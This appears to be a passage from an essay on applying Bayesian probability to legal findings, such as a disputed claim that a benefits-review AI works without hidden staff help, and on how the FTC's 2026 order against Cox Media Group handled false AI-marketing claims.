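All these figures are invented, and a small change to one of them can reverse the result. If the ratio for the refusal were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the final probability would be 48 percent and the supplier would lose. The starting point matters even more. The three ratios multiply to 4.5, so the supplier wins whenever the starting probability is above about 18 percent. A judge who started at 10 percent would end at 33 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would end at 82 percent.

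Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both if the claim is true and if the rival is. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) gives an example where multiplying would go badly wrong. A robbery takes 15 minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m. One witness sees the accused half a mile away at 3:10, and another sees him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him look more suspicious, because he was nearby. Together they clear him, because they leave no gap long enough for the robbery.

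In the benefits case, the supplier's study may have used the same kind of claims as the agency's blind test. If so, a program that passed the test would probably do well in the study too, whichever explanation is true, and the study would add almost nothing. Without the study's ratio of 1.5, the final probability would be 43 percent and the supplier would lose. Lazic suggests judging linked evidence as a group, so the judge should ask how likely the test and study results are together instead of counting the study as a second success.

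The percentages also depend on one of the two explanations being right. There might be a third, for example that the program matches trained staff but employees correct the hardest claims anyway. The program would then pass the test, and its maker would still have a reason to hide the logs.

With a result this close to 50 percent, one more record could decide the case. If the procedure still allows it, the judge could order the supplier's staffing agencies to produce their invoices.

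### Objections to the arithmetic

Tribe was responding to a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to have experts show jurors how much a piece of statistical evidence should change their minds. In their example, a woman has been stabbed to death, and a palm print on the knife resembles her boyfriend's. One person in a thousand has such a print. A juror who had thought it 25 percent likely that he killed her should now think it 99.7 percent likely.

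Tribe noticed that this calculation leaves out the chance that someone framed the boyfriend and assumes that a killer would always leave a matching print, though he might wear gloves. When Tribe set the chance of a frame-up and the chance that the killer would leave no matching print at 10 percent each, the answer fell to about 75 percent. He warned that people who calculate tend to neglect factors that are hard to quantify.

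The same thing can happen with a hidden system. Suppose there were a one in five chance that the 400 test files had leaked to the supplier, which would let any program pass. The final probability in the table would fall from 53 percent to about 26 percent, and nobody could detect the problem from the error count alone.

Tribe also objected that few jurors can turn a vague impression into an accurate number. He argued that a juror who must state a probability of guilt before hearing the defense is no longer treating the accused as innocent, and that a jury that convicts while announcing a 5 percent doubt tells the accused that it accepts that risk of punishing an innocent person. The last objection applies only to criminal trials, and the second applies mainly to them.

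English judges reached a similar view in *Regina v Adams* (1996). Denis Adams was convicted of rape because his DNA matched the sample, and a prosecution expert put the chance of a random man matching at 1 in 200 million. There was no other evidence against him. He was 37, the victim had described a man of 20 to 25, she didn't pick him out of a line-up, and he had an alibi. A defense expert showed the jurors how to combine all this evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds formula. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction but criticized the method. Lord Justice Rose said that jurors who broadly agreed about the evidence might still choose different percentages, and could settle the difference only by taking an average that reflected nobody's view. These remarks were not a binding part of the decision, according to the Open University's *Bayesian fundamentalism*. The Court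 of Appeal took the same view in a second appeal in 1997, according to LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)*.

The *Adams* case also supplies a good reply to Tribe. According to Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?*, the expert's calculation showed that on reasonable assumptions the case against Adams was only moderately strong. The formula helped the jury see past the impressive figure of "1 in 200 million". Without it, the jurors still had to weigh that figure against an alibi by intuition. Saks and Kidd's *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980) argues that leaving calculation out of trials exposes decisions to the biases of intuition.

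The objection about vague impressions is weaker when people use ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) notes that nobody has to assign an exact probability to every fact. In the benefits case, the judge could try starting points from 10 to 50 percent and would find that the outcome changes. For linked evidence, *Bayes and the Law* recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record which facts affect which others. Software can then do the calculation, but the user still has to supply the numbers.

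Most of the objections also concern juries. Tribe accepted in a footnote that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn not to neglect what is hard to count. A regulator's staff, or a judge sitting alone, can do the arithmetic as a check and then explain the decision in words. Lazic says the method doesn't require explicit calculation. If the check shows that the case depends on one assumption, for example about whether the test files leaked, the written reasons should say so, so that the losing side knows what to challenge on appeal.

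### Wording the finding

The judge decides that the study overlaps with the test and gives it no extra weight. The claim is then 43 percent likely to be true, so the supplier has not proved it. That figure depends on starting at 20 percent, but starting at 50 percent, the same evidence makes the claim 75 percent likely to be true. When a reasonable change in the starting point moves the answer across 50 percent, the judge should write "not shown," even if the claim seems more likely false than true. The judge should write "false" only when there is good evidence of the opposite, such as a schedule of employees who corrected the program's answers.

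Whether a decision says "false" or "not shown" affects people outside the case. Another agency that reads "false" will assume that somebody found the hidden staff, and won't know to ask for the logs as it would after reading "not shown."

A careful finding might read:

> The supplier has not shown that version 4.1, with the agency's settings, reviewed housing benefit claims in ordinary use without staff help and as accurately as trained reviewers. This is not a finding that the claim is false or that employees took part. The evidence is close to evenly balanced, and the supplier refused to let a neutral expert read its staffing logs. On November 9, 2026, version 4.1 answered 400 old claims in under ten minutes and made 17 errors, while trained reviewers made 19 on the same claims. The claims were all in English, and none involved a disability. These findings apply only until December 1, 2027,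 and only to versions with the same model, settings and instructions. Complete staffing logs for September to November 2026 would be a reason to look at the question again.

The test result has its own paragraph because it remains true whichever side wins. The expiry date keeps the supplier from quoting that result in 2030 to sell a different product.

A judge must also decide whether to assess the two parts of the claim separately. Suppose the system is 70 percent likely to work unaided and 70 percent likely to be as accurate as staff. Each part meets the civil standard, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 percent, which falls below it. Legal theorists call this the conjunction paradox, and *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof* (Di Bello, 2019) defends the probabilistic account of legal proof against it. The contract pays only if both parts are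 true, so the judge should assess them together. Separate findings are more useful to an agency that cares about accuracy but not about whether people help.

### When doubt remains

The agency still has a system that might be good, and the finding does not require the agency to either trust it completely or discard it.

The agency could approve the system on the condition that an employee reviews every refusal, because a family wrongly refused housing benefit can lose its home. Version 4.1 could still approve claims by itself. If the system handled 10,000 claims a month and refused 2,000 of them, reviews of ten minutes each would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. The agency would then have much less need to know how accurate the refusals are. It could also make access to the staffing logs a condition of renewing the contract.

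Approval should require retesting after updates, but a full blind test after every small change would be too expensive. The agency could keep a secret set of 300 old claims and run them through the system after each update. If more than a few answers changed, it would order a new blind test with fresh files. It would also need to rerun them at random times, since a supplier can change a system prompt without telling anyone.

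A regulator can forbid the supplier to repeat the claim without evidence, even if nobody can establish whether the claim is true. The order should also cover similar wording and later versions of the system. Otherwise, the supplier could simply replace "unaided" with "fully automatic."

The parties can also rewrite the contract so that payment no longer depends on a hidden fact, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they replaced a condition about the arrival of AGI with dates. The agency could pay the higher fee for any six-month period when appeal tribunals overturn fewer than 3 percent of the system's refusals. Both sides can count those decisions. But many people never appeal, and the supplier would profit if the refusal letters discouraged them. Randomly checking refusals that nobody appealed would reduce that problem.

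### Cox Media Group

The FTC's 2026 case against CMG Media Corporation, known as Cox Media Group, shows what such an order can contain. From 2023 to mid-2024, CMG sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. CMG said that the service used AI to analyze conversations near people's phones and televisions and identify those who were ready to buy, and that these people had agreed to this.

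The FTC's complaint alleges that the service used no voice data. It also alleges that CMG was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that many of the people on them lived nowhere near the customer's business. CMG neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evidence of what it had bought and resold was enough to support the word "false" without any need to examine an algorithm. The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) contrasts the case with several recent ones in which the FTC alleged only that companies lacked enough evidence for their claims.

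The final order, issued on August 26, 2026, lasts 20 years. CMG must pay $880,000 to compensate customers, and two smaller firms must pay $25,000 each under similar orders. DLA Piper notes that without a settlement the FTC would have needed a second lawsuit to get any money. The other main terms are:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ban on misrepresentation | Covers the qualities of CMG's marketing services, voice data, people's consent and geographic targeting |
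| Records | CMG must keep whatever it relied on for a claim, and any test or complaint that contradicts it, for five years after it last makes the claim |
| Sworn report | After one year, CMG must describe how it is complying |
| Inspection | CMG must hand over records within ten days of a written request, and FTC staff may pose as customers |

Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

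The FTC order against Cox Media Group (CMG) forbids misrepresentation and requires the company to keep its evidence, but it doesn't require CMG to have reliable evidence before it makes a claim. The order against Workado, the seller of the AI-writing detector, does include that requirement. The trade publication PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI* (2026) overstates the CMG order by describing it as creating a duty to substantiate claims. The FTC's general substantiation rule still applies to CMG, but breaking that rule doesn't by itself bring the penalties for violating an order.

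The Workado wording is better for an order against a company that really does run a hidden system, because the FTC would only have to show that the company's evidence for a new claim about the system was inadequate. Under CMG's order, the FTC would have to show that the claim was untrue or misleading.

The FTC's description of the facts also limited the remedies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked it to expand the orders against the two smaller firms to ban surveillance products and require the firms to delete data and destroy any algorithms built from it. In a letter on the day it issued the orders, the FTC (2026) refused because the eavesdropping had never happened. That answer makes sense only if the FTC was confident that the service didn't listen to anyone. If it could have said only that listening was "not shown," it would have had good reason to order the companies to search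 for voice recordings and delete any they found.
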